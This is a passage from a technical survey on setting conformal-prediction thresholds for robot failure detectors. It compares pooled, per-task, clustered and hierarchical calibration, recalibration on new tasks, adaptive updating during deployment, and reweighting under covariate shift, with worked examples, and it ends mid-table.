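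GR00T's high failure rate also makes the measured results look better than they might elsewhere. In the certified runs, 68% to 86% of alarms on unseen tasks were real, depending on the limits. But if 58% of rollouts fail, random alarms would be right 58% of the time.

The bound held on unseen tasks in every certified run for false-alarm limits up to 30%, in 8 of 10 runs at 40%, and in 7 of 10 at 50%. Podolinsky and colleagues attribute the misses to the failure rate, which they estimated from seen tasks and which can be very different for a new skill. They say that using the unseen tasks' own failure rate removes most of the misses. In their results, this removes both misses at the 40% limit, but at 50% the number of misses rises from three to four. A likely reason is that the false-alarm rate drifted above the 50% limit, averaging 59.2%.

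They also suggest tracking the failure rate with a moving average during deployment. This requires someone to record whether each rollout succeeded, and those records would also show how many successful rollouts had set off the alarm.

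## Should thresholds be set per task or pooled across tasks?

*SAFE* and VLA-TuG both set their thresholds from the successful rollouts of all seen tasks pooled together. A developer could instead calibrate each task separately, calibrate groups of similar tasks, or draw one successful rollout from each task so that the data points are tasks instead of rollouts. All four options use the same rank rule and keep the false-alarm rate at or below the target α, but each does so for a different kind of new rollout.

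| Option | Source of the threshold | New successes the guarantee covers | Least data for a 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | All calibration successes together | Those from the same mix of tasks | 9 successes in total |
| Per-task | Successes of one task | Those on that task | 9 successes on every task |
| Clustered | Successes of a group of similar tasks | Those from the same mix of tasks within the group | 9 successes per group, plus those used to form the groups |
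| One per task | One random success from each task | Those on a new task, averaged over new tasks | 1 success on each of 9 tasks |

### A worked example

Suppose the target false alarm rate is 10%, and the peak scores of successful rollouts are spread evenly from 0 to 1 on task A and from 0.5 to 1.5 on task B. The calibration set has equal shares of both and is large enough that sampling error is negligible. A pooled threshold of 1.3 meets the target overall, but it flags 0% of successes on A and 20% on B. Separate thresholds of 0.9 for A and 1.4 for B would give a 10% false alarm rate on each task.

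The pooled threshold also misses failures on A with peak scores between 0.9 and 1.3, which A's own threshold would catch. Successes on A never score above 1, so a rollout there that peaks at 1.2 can only be a failure, but the pooled threshold doesn't flag it. On B, the pooled threshold catches a few more failures than B's own would, those with peaks between 1.3 and 1.4.

In the next table, we assume that the peaks of failed rollouts are spread evenly from 0.7 to 1.7 on A and from 1.2 to 2.2 on B.

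| Task | False alarms, pooled | False alarms, per-task | Detection, pooled | Detection, per-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| B | 20% | 10% | 90% | 80% |

If both tasks fail equally often, the per-task thresholds catch 80% of failures and the pooled threshold catches 65%, at the same overall false-alarm rate.

The robot then receives a new task, C, where the detector's score peaks between 1 and 2 in successful rollouts. The pooled threshold raises a false alarm in 70% of these rollouts. Per-task calibration provides no threshold for C. Using A's threshold would flag every successful rollout, and using B's would flag 60%.

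### An average over tasks or a promise for each one

The pooled guarantee can hide large differences between groups. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The classifier outputs a set of possible labels for each photograph and makes an error when the set leaves out the correct one. This is mathematically the same as a false alarm, because the correct label's score has crossed the threshold. With a pooled threshold and a 10% target, the error rate was 10.2% overall, but 49.2% for water jugs and 0.8% for flamingos.

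A pooled threshold also depends on how many successes each task contributes. If 90% of the calibration successes in the worked example came from task A, the threshold would fall to 0.95 and the false-alarm rate on task B would rise to 55%. Calibration uses only successes, so even if a developer records the same number of rollouts for every task, the tasks the policy is best at will count most toward the threshold.

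Per-task calibration is an example of group-conditional, or Mondrian, conformal prediction. It applies the rank rule within each group, so the guarantee holds for every group separately. The developer can define the groups in any way that doesn't depend on the calibration scores. For example, picking up a cup and picking up a bowl could count as one task or two. Finer groups give more specific guarantees but leave fewer successful rollouts for setting each threshold. The system also has to identify which group the current rollout belongs to, which is harder when people phrase their instructions freely.

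A separate threshold also allows for the length of a task, because it comes from successes that took about as long.

The main weakness of per-task thresholds is noise. With ten successes and a 10% target for false alarms, the threshold is the highest of the ten peaks. Ding and colleagues calculate that such a threshold has a 10.7% chance of a long-run false-alarm rate above 20%. Among ten tasks calibrated this way, on average about one would have more than twice the intended rate. The guarantee still holds for each task, because it bounds the false-alarm rate averaged over calibration sets.

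### Sharing a threshold among similar tasks

Ding and colleagues propose a compromise called clustered conformal prediction. They developed it for classes of images, and *Beyond Procedure* (2026) gives a version for arbitrary groups, which could be robot tasks. For tasks, the procedure would be:

1. Split the calibration successes at random into a clustering set and a threshold set.
2. Summarise each task's scores in the clustering set by a few quantiles, such as the median and the 90th percentile.
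3. Group tasks with similar quantiles, using a standard algorithm called k-means.
4. Apply the rank rule to the threshold set of each cluster.
5. Use the pooled threshold for any task with too few successes to place in a cluster.

If every task in a cluster had the same score distribution, the guarantee would hold for each task. In practice, the distributions differ a little. Ding and colleagues prove that the error rate for any group in a cluster is at most α + ε, where ε is the largest Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between two groups in the cluster.

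Suppose we cluster task A with a task whose successes peak between 0.05 and 1.05. The distance between them is 0.05, so with a 10% target neither task's false-alarm rate can be above 15%. The shared threshold is 0.925, which gives actual rates of 7.5% for task A and 12.5% for the other task. Tasks A and B are 0.5 apart, so the bound for clustering them would be a useless 60%.

Ding and colleagues measured how far each class's coverage (the share of its images whose label set includes the correct label) was from the 90% target. The table shows the average gap on ImageNet, in percentage points, for one of their scores.

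| Calibration examples per class | Pooled | Per-class | Clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2 | 7.7 | 4.9 |
| 20 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 3.9 |
| 50 | 5.3 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| 75 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

More data did not reduce the pooled threshold's gap, because the gap comes from real differences between classes. Per-class thresholds did worst with 10 examples per class, which was too few for a finite threshold in many classes. At that size, their label sets contained 354 of the 1,000 labels on average, compared with 1.9 for the pooled threshold. For robots, the equivalent would be a failure detector that never raises an alarm on many tasks.

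Ding and colleagues recommend pooling when most groups have fewer than about 10 examples, and clustering when most have around 20 to 75. They consider per-group thresholds a good choice once even the rarest group has about 100 examples, but warn that these cutoffs depend on the data and the score.

Their clustering recipe suits hundreds of groups better than a dozen. *SAFE*'s real-robot experiments had 13 tasks with 30 successes each. Even if all of those successes were available for calibration, the recipe would use only about 15% of them for clustering, which is four or five per task. With a 10% target, it needs nine to place a task in a cluster, so nearly every task would get the pooled threshold. A developer could reserve more successes for clustering, but that would leave fewer for setting the thresholds. LIBERO-X has 218 tasks but only about four successes for each, so most of its tasks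 would also get the pooled threshold.

Developers could avoid this problem by grouping tasks by type, such as opening drawers or stacking objects, without looking at their scores. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) compares clusters based on scores with clusters from a known hierarchy of classes. It concludes that score-based clusters are optimal for conformal prediction, but a hierarchy gives more insight into the underlying process.

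In robotics, a hierarchy also lets a developer assign a new task to a group before the robot has tried it. The new task's false-alarm rate then depends on how closely its scores resemble the group's.

### Treating each task as one data point

A guarantee for tasks absent from calibration has to account for how much tasks differ. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) studies a similar problem for grouped data, such as predicting a measurement of a new patient from repeated measurements of other patients. One of its methods uses only one randomly chosen observation from each group. For a robot, this means picking one successful rollout at random from each of K calibration tasks and applying the rank rule to their K peaks.

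If the new task comes from the same population as the K calibration tasks, the peak of a success on it is equally likely to have any rank among the K + 1 peaks. The threshold is therefore finite only if α is at least 1/(K + 1). This minimum is 12.5% for the 7 seen tasks in *SAFE*'s LIBERO-10 experiments, 9.1% for 10 tasks, and 0.6% for the 175 tasks left after Podolinsky and colleagues held out 43 of their 218 LIBERO-X tasks. Recording more rollouts of the same tasks doesn't lower it.

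The guarantee holds only if the calibration tasks and the new task are like random draws from one population. Calibrating on ten convenient laboratory tasks and then sending the robot into people's kitchens violates this condition. Holding out a whole skill also violates it, because a random draw would rarely leave out every task of one kind. Tasks on which the policy never succeeded supply no peaks, so the calibration set also under-represents hard tasks.

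The calibration tasks must also be absent from the detector's training data, because the new task is absent from it. If a developer with seven tasks trains the detector on four and calibrates on three, the lowest possible target is 25%. With a score that needs no training, such as STAC, the developer could calibrate on all seven. The same reasoning applies to the policy. If it trained on demonstrations of the calibration tasks but not of the new one, it may behave differently on the new task in ways that change the scores.

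Even when these conditions hold, the guarantee is an average over future tasks. Suppose A, B and C from the worked example are the whole population, with two used for calibration and the third new. With two calibration tasks, the lowest false-alarm rate we can target is one third, and the threshold is the higher of the two peaks. The false-alarm rate is 0% if A is the new task, 12.5% if it is B and 87.5% if it is C. These rates average exactly one third, so the guarantee holds even though the rate on task C is far higher.

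Using one success per task also makes the threshold depend heavily on which successes the developer picks. Dunn and colleagues simulated a single dataset with 100 groups of 100 observations, then randomly picked one observation from each group and repeated this 1,000 times. The lower end of their 90% prediction interval ranged from −3.6 to −1.7.

Lee, Barber and Willett (2023) avoid this in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* by using every observation. Applied to robots, their method gives each of the K calibration tasks a weight of 1/(K + 1), divided equally among its successes. The remaining 1/(K + 1) goes to an imaginary peak at infinity, which stands in for the new task. The threshold is the lowest score for which the peaks at or below it have a total weight of at least 1 − α. The false-alarm rate on a new task is then at most α on average and, if no two peaks are equal,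 at least α − 2/(K + 1).

This can greatly reduce the detection rate when there are few tasks. With 10 calibration tasks and a 10% target, the weight at infinity raises the threshold from the 90th percentile of the weighted calibration peaks to the 99th. In the earlier example with normally distributed peaks, this would reduce the detection rate from 76% to 37%, even if the tasks did not differ at all. With 175 tasks, the threshold is at about the 90.5th percentile, so the guarantee barely reduces the detection rate.

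The same theory gives ordinary pooling a weaker guarantee on new tasks. Lee and colleagues prove that a method that averages the groups' score distributions, and reserves no weight for the new group, has an error rate of at most α + (1 − α)/(K + 1). The same limit applies to a pooled threshold if every calibration task contributes equally many successes, because the pooled threshold is then at least as strict. With a 10% target, the limit is about 21% for 7 tasks, 18% for 10 and 10.5% for 175. As before, the tasks must come from one population and be absent from the detector's training data.

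Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches in simulations with a target error rate of 20%. With 10 calibration groups, the error rate was 23.4% for pooling and 14.5% for the stricter method, which includes the reserved weight. With 50 groups, the rates were 20.5% and 18.7%. Pooling produced too many false alarms and the stricter method too few, but both came closer to the target with more groups.

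A few successes on the new task can help when there are too few calibration tasks for the stricter method to set a finite threshold. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) combines early observations from a new group with data from other groups. In the paper's simulations with 10 calibration groups, Lee and colleagues' method could not produce a finite threshold at a 5% target, but the combined method could after the new group had supplied 14 observations.

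It assumes that a group's size is unrelated to the distribution of its data. This is doubtful for robots if the size is the number of successes in a fixed number of attempts, because easier tasks then form larger groups. A developer could avoid the problem by recording attempts at each task until a fixed number succeed.

### What robotics researchers do

Robotics papers use both pooled and per-task thresholds, mostly depending on whether they study unseen tasks.

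| Study | Threshold | Calibration data |
|---|---|---|
| *SAFE*, LIBERO-10 | Pooled | Successes among 140 rollouts of 7 tasks |
| FailureSpot, LIBERO-10 | Pooled | At most 60 successes from 3 tasks |
| VLA-TuG, LIBERO-X | Pooled | 66 to 90 successes |
| *VLA-FAIL*, real robot | Per-task | 20 successes per task |
| Huang and colleagues, surgical robot | Per-task | 19 successes per task |
| Römer and colleagues, FIPER | Per-task | A small set of successes from the given task |

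Pooling thresholds across tasks was impractical in some of these studies. Huang and colleagues trained a separate policy and detector for each of their four surgical tasks, so the scores came from different networks and had no common scale. *SAFE* notes that Xu and colleagues also evaluated only single-task policies.

With generalist policies, there is more of a choice about whether to set thresholds per task. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) sets a constant threshold for each task at the 0.9 quantile of the calibration peaks. This calculation omits the extra 1 in the rank rule, which matters when there are few rollouts. With 20 calibration successes, the 0.9 quantile is the 18th-smallest peak, and the expected false-alarm rate is 3/21, or 14.3%, instead of 10%.

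*VLA-FAIL* also sets constant thresholds for each real-robot task, with a 5% target. With 20 successes, the rank rule selects the highest peak, so one unusual success can raise the threshold and cause the detector to miss failures, as *VLA-FAIL* warns. The detector raises an alarm when either of its two scores crosses its own threshold. If each threshold allows a false-alarm rate of 1/21, or 4.8%, the combined rate could be as high as 9.5%. FIPER avoids this increase because it raises an alarm only when both of its scores are above their thresholds.

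VLA-TuG's pooled threshold comes close to using one success per task. When Podolinsky and colleagues held out 43 tasks, they calibrated the threshold on about 10% of the rollouts from the other 175. At the average success rate, that is roughly 74 successes, or fewer than one for every two tasks. The threshold therefore didn't depend on many repetitions of a few tasks, but false-alarm rates on unseen tasks still averaged well above their targets across the 14 runs.

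The likely reasons are that the detector had been trained on the calibration tasks and that eight of the 14 runs held out whole skills. Switching to Lee and colleagues' weights would not fix either problem.

Researchers can also pool tasks when they evaluate a detector. *EQC* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents a policy that improves its actions step by step using a learned energy function, and detects failures from irregularities in that process. It reports failure detection on pooled rollouts from LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered scenes and instructions. Pooled results can't show whether false alarms are concentrated in a few tasks.

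We found no study that compares pooled and per-task thresholds on the same robot data. The rollouts published with *SAFE* would allow a small test. With π0 on LIBERO-10, each seen task has about 17 successes outside the training set. Nine of these could set a per-task threshold with a 10% target, leaving eight for testing. That is too few to judge any single task but enough for a rough comparison across all seven seen tasks. For now, the best evidence comes from other fields, such as Ding and colleagues' work on images, but robot tasks may not differ as much as classes of photographs do.

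### When each option makes sense

Per-task thresholds are the best choice for a robot that repeats a short list of known tasks, such as a surgical robot with four procedures, if the developer can collect enough successful runs of each. They also let the developer choose a different target false-alarm rate for each task. An operator might tolerate frequent false alarms when the robot handles a needle but not when it wipes a table.

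The strongest argument for pooling is that some differences in scores between tasks reflect real differences in risk. If the score were an accurate probability of failure, a single threshold would catch the most failures for a given overall false-alarm rate, because it would stop the robot at the same level of risk on every task. Separate thresholds would allow more risk on failure-prone tasks just because high scores are normal there.

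But this argument holds only if a score means the same thing on every task, which isn't reliably true of current detectors. SAFE-MLP's score, for example, partly measures elapsed time. A developer can check whether scores are comparable by comparing the peak scores of successful rollouts across the seen tasks. If the peaks are similar, pooling loses little and gives a more stable threshold. If they differ as much as those of A and B, a pooled threshold will miss failures on one task and raise too many false alarms on another.

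For a task with no rollouts, the realistic options are a pooled threshold, a threshold from similar tasks, or Lee and colleagues' method. With about ten calibration tasks, their method gives either no usable threshold or one so high that the detector misses many failures. It becomes attractive with a hundred or more calibration tasks, provided they resemble the tasks people will request.

A robot could use per-task thresholds for the tasks it performs every day and a pooled threshold for unfamiliar ones. Once it has enough successful runs of a new task, it could switch that task to its own threshold.

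## How many rollouts does it take to recalibrate on a new task?

A developer can set a threshold for a new task after nine successful rollouts if the target false-alarm rate is 10%, or after 19 if it is 5%. The false-alarm guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, but the developer has only one, and with so few rollouts its threshold can produce a false-alarm rate far from the target.

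### What 19 successes can promise

When the threshold is the k-th smallest of n calibration peaks, the robot's long-run false-alarm rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − k and k. This assumes that the successful rollouts are independent and that no two peaks are equal. Angelopoulos and Bates credit the result to Vladimir Vovk and state it for the share of cases without an error, which is one minus the false-alarm rate. Because the distribution depends only on n and k, a developer can calculate the risk of a high false-alarm rate before collecting any data.

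With 19 successes and a 5% target, the threshold is the highest of the 19 peak scores. The long-run false-alarm rate exceeds 10% only if all 19 peaks fall below the top tenth of the distribution of peak scores, and the probability of that is 0.9^19, or 13.5%. The same calculation gives a 38% chance of a rate above 5% and a 1.4% chance of one above 20%. Huang and colleagues calibrated four surgical tasks this way. If the calibrations are independent, there is a 44% chance that at least one of the tasks has a false-alarm rate above 10%.

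The detection rate varies even more. In the earlier example with normally distributed peaks, an exact 5% threshold would catch 64% of failures. When the threshold is the highest peak from 19 successes, the detection rate is between 29% and 79% in the middle 80% of calibration sets. With 199 successes, that range narrows to 56% to 70%.

This happens on real robots too. The feature-distance score in *VLA-FAIL* caught only 7% of X-VLA's failures on a task with blocks, with no false alarms, when its threshold was the highest of 20 peaks. The score itself was not that bad, since its area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on a chosen threshold, was 0.83 out of a maximum of 1.

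Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration points, which typically keeps the error rate between 8% and 12% for a 10% target. If only successful rollouts count as calibration points, a policy that succeeds 40% of the time would need about 2,500 rollouts of one task. Resampling a small set of successes doesn't replace collecting more. Ward and colleagues average their threshold over 32 random halves of the held-out successes, which makes it depend less on how they split the data, but it still depends on which successes they recorded.

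### Certifying a threshold

A developer may want a stronger guarantee than a good average false-alarm rate, such as 90% confidence that the rate on the new task is at most 10%. The simplest way to get this is to fix a threshold in advance, perhaps the pooled one, run the policy on the new task until it has succeeded 22 times, and check that none of those successes raised an alarm. If the true rate were above 10%, the chance of seeing no alarm in 22 successes would be below 0.9^22, or 9.8%. Lowering the limit to 5% at the same confidence takes 45 successes without an alarm.

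The table shows roughly how many rollouts this takes on average for policies with different success rates.

| Goal | Successes | Rollouts at 80% success | Rollouts at 40% | Rollouts at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite threshold, 10% target | 9 | 11 | 23 | 90 |
| Finite threshold, 5% target | 19 | 24 | 48 | 190 |
| At most 10%, with 90% confidence | 22 | 28 | 55 | 220 |
| At most 5%, with 90% confidence | 45 | 56 | 113 | 450 |

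Many good thresholds fail this test. If the true false-alarm rate is 5%, the chance of 22 successes without an alarm is only 32%. If one alarm is allowed, a 10% limit requires 38 successes, and the chance of passing rises to 43%. The developer has to choose between these plans before starting, because someone who restarts the count after every alarm will eventually get 22 successes in a row without an alarm at almost any threshold.

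If the pooled threshold passes with no alarms, the developer can usually do better by lowering it to the highest of the 22 peaks. By the Beta formula, the long-run rate at that threshold has the same 9.8% chance of exceeding 10%. The lower threshold catches at least as many failures and needs no further rollouts.

Far fewer rollouts are enough to expose a very bad threshold. In the worked example with tasks A, B and C, the pooled threshold flagged 70% of successes on task C. At that rate, the chance that five successes would all go unflagged is 0.3^5, or about 0.2%. Five successes would almost certainly have revealed this problem, though they are too few to certify a threshold.

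### A robot with 12 to 14 successes

Real-robot experiments can quickly run short of calibration data. In those of Podolinsky and colleagues, only 145 of 399 rollouts succeeded. After they split the data, each run had 12 to 14 calibration successes from seven tasks, an average of two or fewer per task.

With so few rollouts, a finite threshold exists only for target rates of about 7% and above. At a 10% target, the threshold is the highest peak among those rollouts. Even on the seen tasks, there would be a 23% to 28% chance that the long-run rate at this threshold exceeds 10%.

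The joint certificate for false alarms and early detection could not be obtained. At the p-value of 0.0025 that Podolinsky and colleagues require, 13 successful rollouts with no alarms could at best certify that the false-alarm rate is no higher than 37%, before any test of missed failures. At 90% confidence, testing a single threshold fixed in advance would lower that limit to 16%.

Calibrating each task separately would not have solved the problem. An average task had about 18 successes, so even a developer who used all of them for calibration would fall short of the 22 needed to certify a 10% limit.

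### Borrowing from other tasks

Data from earlier tasks can supply some of the missing information. Peak scores on a new task may be higher or more spread out but otherwise have a similar distribution. If so, a handful of successful rollouts can show where the new scores lie, and the earlier data can show how far above that level to set the threshold.

Suppose a developer has five successes on the new task, whose peaks have mean m and standard deviation s. The threshold is m + c × s, and the developer finds c as follows:

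1. On each calibration task, pick five successes at random and compute the mean and standard deviation of their peaks.
2. Pick a sixth success from the same task and compute how many of these standard deviations its peak is above the mean.
3. Apply the rank rule to the resulting numbers, one per task.

If the calibration tasks and the new task are exchangeable, and the detector was trained on none of them, the false-alarm rate is at most α. This rate is averaged over tasks and over the choice of successes. A 10% target requires at least nine calibration tasks with six successes each.

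Tasks A, B and C differ only by a shift, so subtracting the mean is enough for tasks like these. With many such tasks for calibration, the threshold for a 10% target is about 0.42 above the mean of the five peaks. The average false-alarm rate on C is then 10% instead of 70%. The rate for any one set of five can still be far from 10%, because their mean is noisy. The rate is 21% if the mean is one standard error too low and 0% if it is one standard error too high.

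A neural network can learn a more flexible version of this adjustment. *Few-shot Conformal Prediction with Auxiliary Tasks* (Fisch, Schuster and colleagues, 2021) trains one model to score examples and another to predict a high quantile of those scores from a few examples of the new task. It then adds a correction computed on calibration tasks that neither model trained on. A robot version would predict the threshold from a few successful rollouts.

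The guarantee from Fisch and colleagues also holds on average across tasks and their examples. An average false-alarm rate of 10% could mean 1% on nine tasks and 91% on the tenth. They tested the method on classifying images, classifying relations between entities in text, and predicting chemical properties for drug discovery.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *PAC Prediction Sets for Meta-Learning*, object to guarantees that hold only on average over tasks. In their example, developers adapt a self-driving car's image classifier to a new region, such as Alaska, and it should be reliable there, not just on average over regions. Their guarantee therefore covers most new tasks individually. Their method uses examples from the new task to adapt the score and sets the threshold entirely from other tasks.

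For failure detection, the goal might be a false-alarm rate of at most 10% on at least 90% of new tasks, with 90% confidence. Park and colleagues' procedure first finds a threshold for each calibration task that keeps that task's false-alarm rate within 10% with 95% confidence, which requires at least 29 successful rollouts per task. From these thresholds, it then picks one high enough for at least 95% of tasks, with 90% confidence. This requires at least 45 calibration tasks, and with exactly 45 the procedure picks the highest threshold.

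That adds up to 1,305 successes, plus those used to adapt the score on each task. LIBERO-X has enough tasks (218) but only about four successes for each. The final threshold also has to be high enough for the tasks with the highest scores. If the calibration set included tasks like C and the score were not adapted, the threshold would be at least 1.9, which is above the peak score of every failure on A. Park and colleagues tested their method on two image datasets, one language dataset and one medical dataset.

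Another option is to mix old and new rollouts in one calibration set and give the new ones extra weight. If the new task's successes have half the total weight, a 10% false-alarm target allows at most 10% of the total weight above the threshold, and therefore at most 20% of the new task's successes. In the normal example with a shift of 1, the false-alarm rate would be about 17%, compared with 39% for the pooled threshold.

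These figures ignore sampling error, which is large for a handful of successes. With five successes on the new task, at most one can be above the mixed threshold, so by the rank argument the false-alarm rate is at most 2/6, or 33%, averaged over possible sets of five successes. This bound holds however different the old tasks are, but it is weak. A stronger bound needs assumptions about how the tasks are related, as in the method of Mallick and colleagues.

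Human demonstrations might also replace some rollouts, since developers often have them already. Huang and colleagues compared the peak scores of successful policy rollouts with those of expert demonstrations kept out of training. Across their four tasks and two camera views, the policy's median peak was 2.2% to 8.4% lower, and the middle half of its peaks covered a narrower range. A threshold set from demonstrations would therefore probably have been too high, giving few false alarms but missing more failures. Huang and colleagues conclude that calibration should use the policy's own rollouts.

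The robot detectors compared in the previous section use ordinary pooled or per-task thresholds, so we can't tell from their results how well these borrowing methods would work for robots.

### Updating the threshold during deployment

A deployed robot produces new rollouts every day. If the task and policy haven't changed, the developer can add each new success to the calibration set and apply the rank rule again. The guarantee stays the same, and the threshold becomes more stable as the set grows.

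Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, doesn't require the new rollouts to resemble the old ones. It keeps the calibration set but changes the target used to compute the threshold. After each successful rollout, the update is:

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − e_t)

Here α is the false-alarm rate the user wants, α_t is the current target, and γ is a small step size. The error e_t is 1 if the rollout raised a false alarm and 0 otherwise. A false alarm lowers α_t, which raises the threshold, and a successful rollout with no alarm does the opposite. When α_t is zero or less, the threshold is infinite, so no alarm is possible.

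This limits the number of false alarms for any sequence of scores. Each false alarm lowers α_t by γ(1 − α), and each quiet success raises it by γα. Since α_t cannot fall more than γ below zero, the number of false alarms in T successes is at most αT + α_1/γ + 1, where α_1 is the starting target. With α = α_1 = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, there are at most 5 false alarms in the first 20 successes (25%) and at most 13 in the first 100 (13%).

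The method can achieve this by switching the detector off. If the first three successes on a new task all raise false alarms, the current target falls from 0.1 to −0.035. The detector then can't raise an alarm until the robot has succeeded eight more times, so it misses every failure in the meantime. A smaller γ reduces these swings but allows more false alarms at the start.

The guarantee holds on average over the robot's whole history. If the robot switches between tasks, a low false alarm rate on a common task can offset a high rate on a rare one. Updating separately for each task would avoid this, but each task would then need its own long record.

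Podolinsky and colleagues leave online calibration to future work, though their preliminary experiments suggest it is computationally feasible. Their detector trains in 6.8 seconds and computes a threshold in under 2 milliseconds. Ward and colleagues recommend adaptive calibration, or refitting the thresholds, for long deployments. Finding out whether each rollout would have succeeded is harder than the computation.

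### When an alarm hides the outcome

If the robot stops at every alarm, nobody learns whether the stopped rollout would have succeeded. All the certification tests above would then be meaningless, because the only recorded successes would be rollouts that never crossed the alarm threshold.

Each recalibration on these records makes the detector more sensitive. Suppose the first threshold flags 10% of successes, and the developer repeatedly sets a new 10% threshold using only the latest completed successes. The second threshold also flags the top tenth of the remaining 90%, so the true false-alarm rate rises to 19%. By the fifth threshold, it is 41%, but the records still contain no false alarms.

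Adaptive conformal inference fails in the same way. In the example above, if e_t is always 0, the current target rises by 0.005 after every recorded success, so it doubles from 10% to 20% after 20 successes and keeps rising.

The cleanest solution is to collect calibration data while the detector runs without raising alarms. A person supervises the robot and steps in only when it is about to cause harm. This is practical for the first few dozen rollouts of a new task, but the detector offers no protection when the policy is least familiar with the task.

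During deployment, the robot could continue under supervision after one in five alarms, chosen at random, and the developer could count each resulting success five times. This corrects the bias on average but works poorly with little data. If the true false-alarm rate is 10%, there is a 64% chance that 22 successes will include no false alarm that the robot was allowed to continue after.

Developers can also count every stopped rollout as a success with an infinitely high peak. This preserves the conformal guarantee because it can only raise the threshold. But if 30 rollouts succeed without an alarm and the robot stops in 10 others, the false-alarm rate among successes is between 0% and 25%, depending on how many of the stopped rollouts would have succeeded. A 10% target would then give an infinite threshold, so the detector would never raise an alarm.

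Corrective actions create a similar problem. In a demonstration by Podolinsky and colleagues, an alarm paused the robot as it was about to miss a mushroom, and adjusting the arm's position led to a successful grasp. Because the policy didn't complete the rollout alone, the success doesn't show that the alarm was false, and the rollout doesn't belong in the calibration set.

### When the policy seldom succeeds

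Successful rollouts for calibration are hardest to collect on the tasks where a threshold set on other tasks is least reliable. VLAs fail more often on unfamiliar tasks, and their scores are also most likely to have shifted there. The number of rollouts needed varies a lot even between similar tasks. Huang and colleagues' policies succeeded in 50% of ordinary rollouts when picking up a needle and in 100% when pulling back tissue, so collecting 19 successes would take about 38 rollouts for the first task and 19 for the second.

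A high false-alarm rate does less harm when successes are rare. If the policy succeeds in 10 of 100 rollouts, a false-alarm rate of 30% interrupts only 3 successful ones. A threshold calibrated on other tasks may be good enough while the policy fails this often, and the developer's time is probably better spent improving the policy.

The same threshold interrupts too many successful rollouts once the policy improves. At a success rate of 80%, a false-alarm rate of 30% would interrupt 24 successful rollouts in every 100. The successes collected for the old calibration may not help much by then, because a weak policy may succeed mainly from easy starting positions, with the object close to the gripper. A better policy also succeeds from harder positions, where scores may be higher. Retraining the policy can also change the internal features that the detector uses, so the developer should collect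 a new calibration set after any major update.

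## Can reweighting old rollouts correct the threshold for a new scene?

Recalibrating on a new task takes successful rollouts of that task, but weighted conformal prediction needs only information about the scenes in which the robot will work. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method for prediction problems in general. It gives more weight to calibration rollouts from scenes that will be more common in deployment, and less to those from rarer ones. This can correct for a change in how often familiar scenes occur, but it can't supply a valid threshold for an object, instruction or skill that was absent from calibration.

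### Weighting the calibration rollouts

Let x be the initial scene of a rollout, meaning the first camera images and the instruction. The weight of the rollout is a ratio:

w(x) = (how likely x is in deployment) / (how likely x is in calibration)

The threshold for a new rollout then follows in four steps:

1. Compute the weights of the n successful calibration rollouts and of the new rollout.
2. Divide each weight by the total of all n + 1, so that the resulting shares add up to 1.
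3. Assign each calibration rollout's share to its peak score, and the new rollout's share to a peak of infinity.
4. Use the lowest score for which the peaks at or below it have a combined share of at least 1 − α.

If all the weights are equal, each share is 1/(n + 1) and the recipe gives the same threshold as the ordinary rank rule.

To see why this works, suppose someone shuffles the n calibration successes together with a new success and hides which one is new. If calibration and deployment had the same mix of scenes, each of the n + 1 rollouts would be equally likely to be the new one. When the mix differs, the chance that a particular rollout is the new one equals its share. So if the rollouts with the highest peaks have a combined share of at most α, the chance that the new one is among them is also at most α. The new peak is unknown until the rollout ends, so step 3 uses infinity in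 its place, which can only raise the threshold.

The threshold depends on the new rollout's initial scene. The first images of that scene are available before the robot moves, so the detector can apply the threshold from the first step onward.

The guarantee requires that, for any given initial scene, the policy's chance of success and the distribution of scores in successful rollouts are the same in deployment as in calibration. Statisticians call this covariate shift. Every scene that can occur in deployment must also have been possible in calibration. The standard method also assumes that the deployment conditions don't depend on the calibration data, as *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out. A developer who sends the robot only to rooms where the calibration rollouts went well would violate this assumption.

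### A robot that moves into dim light

Suppose 10 of 100 calibration successes took place in dim light and 90 in bright light, but in deployment 90% of successes will be in dim light. Each dim rollout then has a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each bright one 0.1/0.9 = 1/9.

Suppose also that the peak scores of successes are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in bright light and from 0.5 to 1.5 in dim light, like those of tasks A and B in the earlier example. With a target false-alarm rate of 10% and no weights, the threshold is about 0.95. It flags 5% of bright successes and 55% of dim ones, so the false-alarm rate in deployment is 50%. With weights and unlimited calibration data, the threshold would be about 1.39. It would flag 11% of dim successes and no bright ones, for a false-alarm rate of 10% in deployment.

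But the developer has only 100 successes, whose weights add up to 100. A new rollout in dim light has a weight of 9, so it carries 9/109, or 8.3%, of the total weight. The method assigns this share to a score of infinity. For any target false-alarm rate below 8.3%, the threshold is then infinite, and the detector never raises an alarm in dim light, which makes up 90% of deployment.

At a 10% target, the new rollout's 8.3% share leaves only 1.7% for calibration peaks above the threshold. Each dim peak also has a share of 8.3%, so none can be above the threshold, which is almost always the highest of the ten dim peaks. The developer could have set the same threshold by discarding the bright rollouts and calibrating on the ten dim ones.

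The effective sample size summarises how much data remains after weighting:

(sum of the calibration weights)² / (sum of their squares)

In this example, the effective number of data points is 100²/(10 × 81 + 90/81), or about 12. The measure is a rule of thumb, but when Tibshirani and colleagues tested it, error rates from weighted calibration varied about as much as those from ordinary calibration with the effective number of data points.

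The next table shows how the result depends on the number of dim successes among the 100, if 90% of successes in deployment are in dim light.

| Dim successes out of 100 | Weight of each | Effective sample size | Lowest usable target in dim light |
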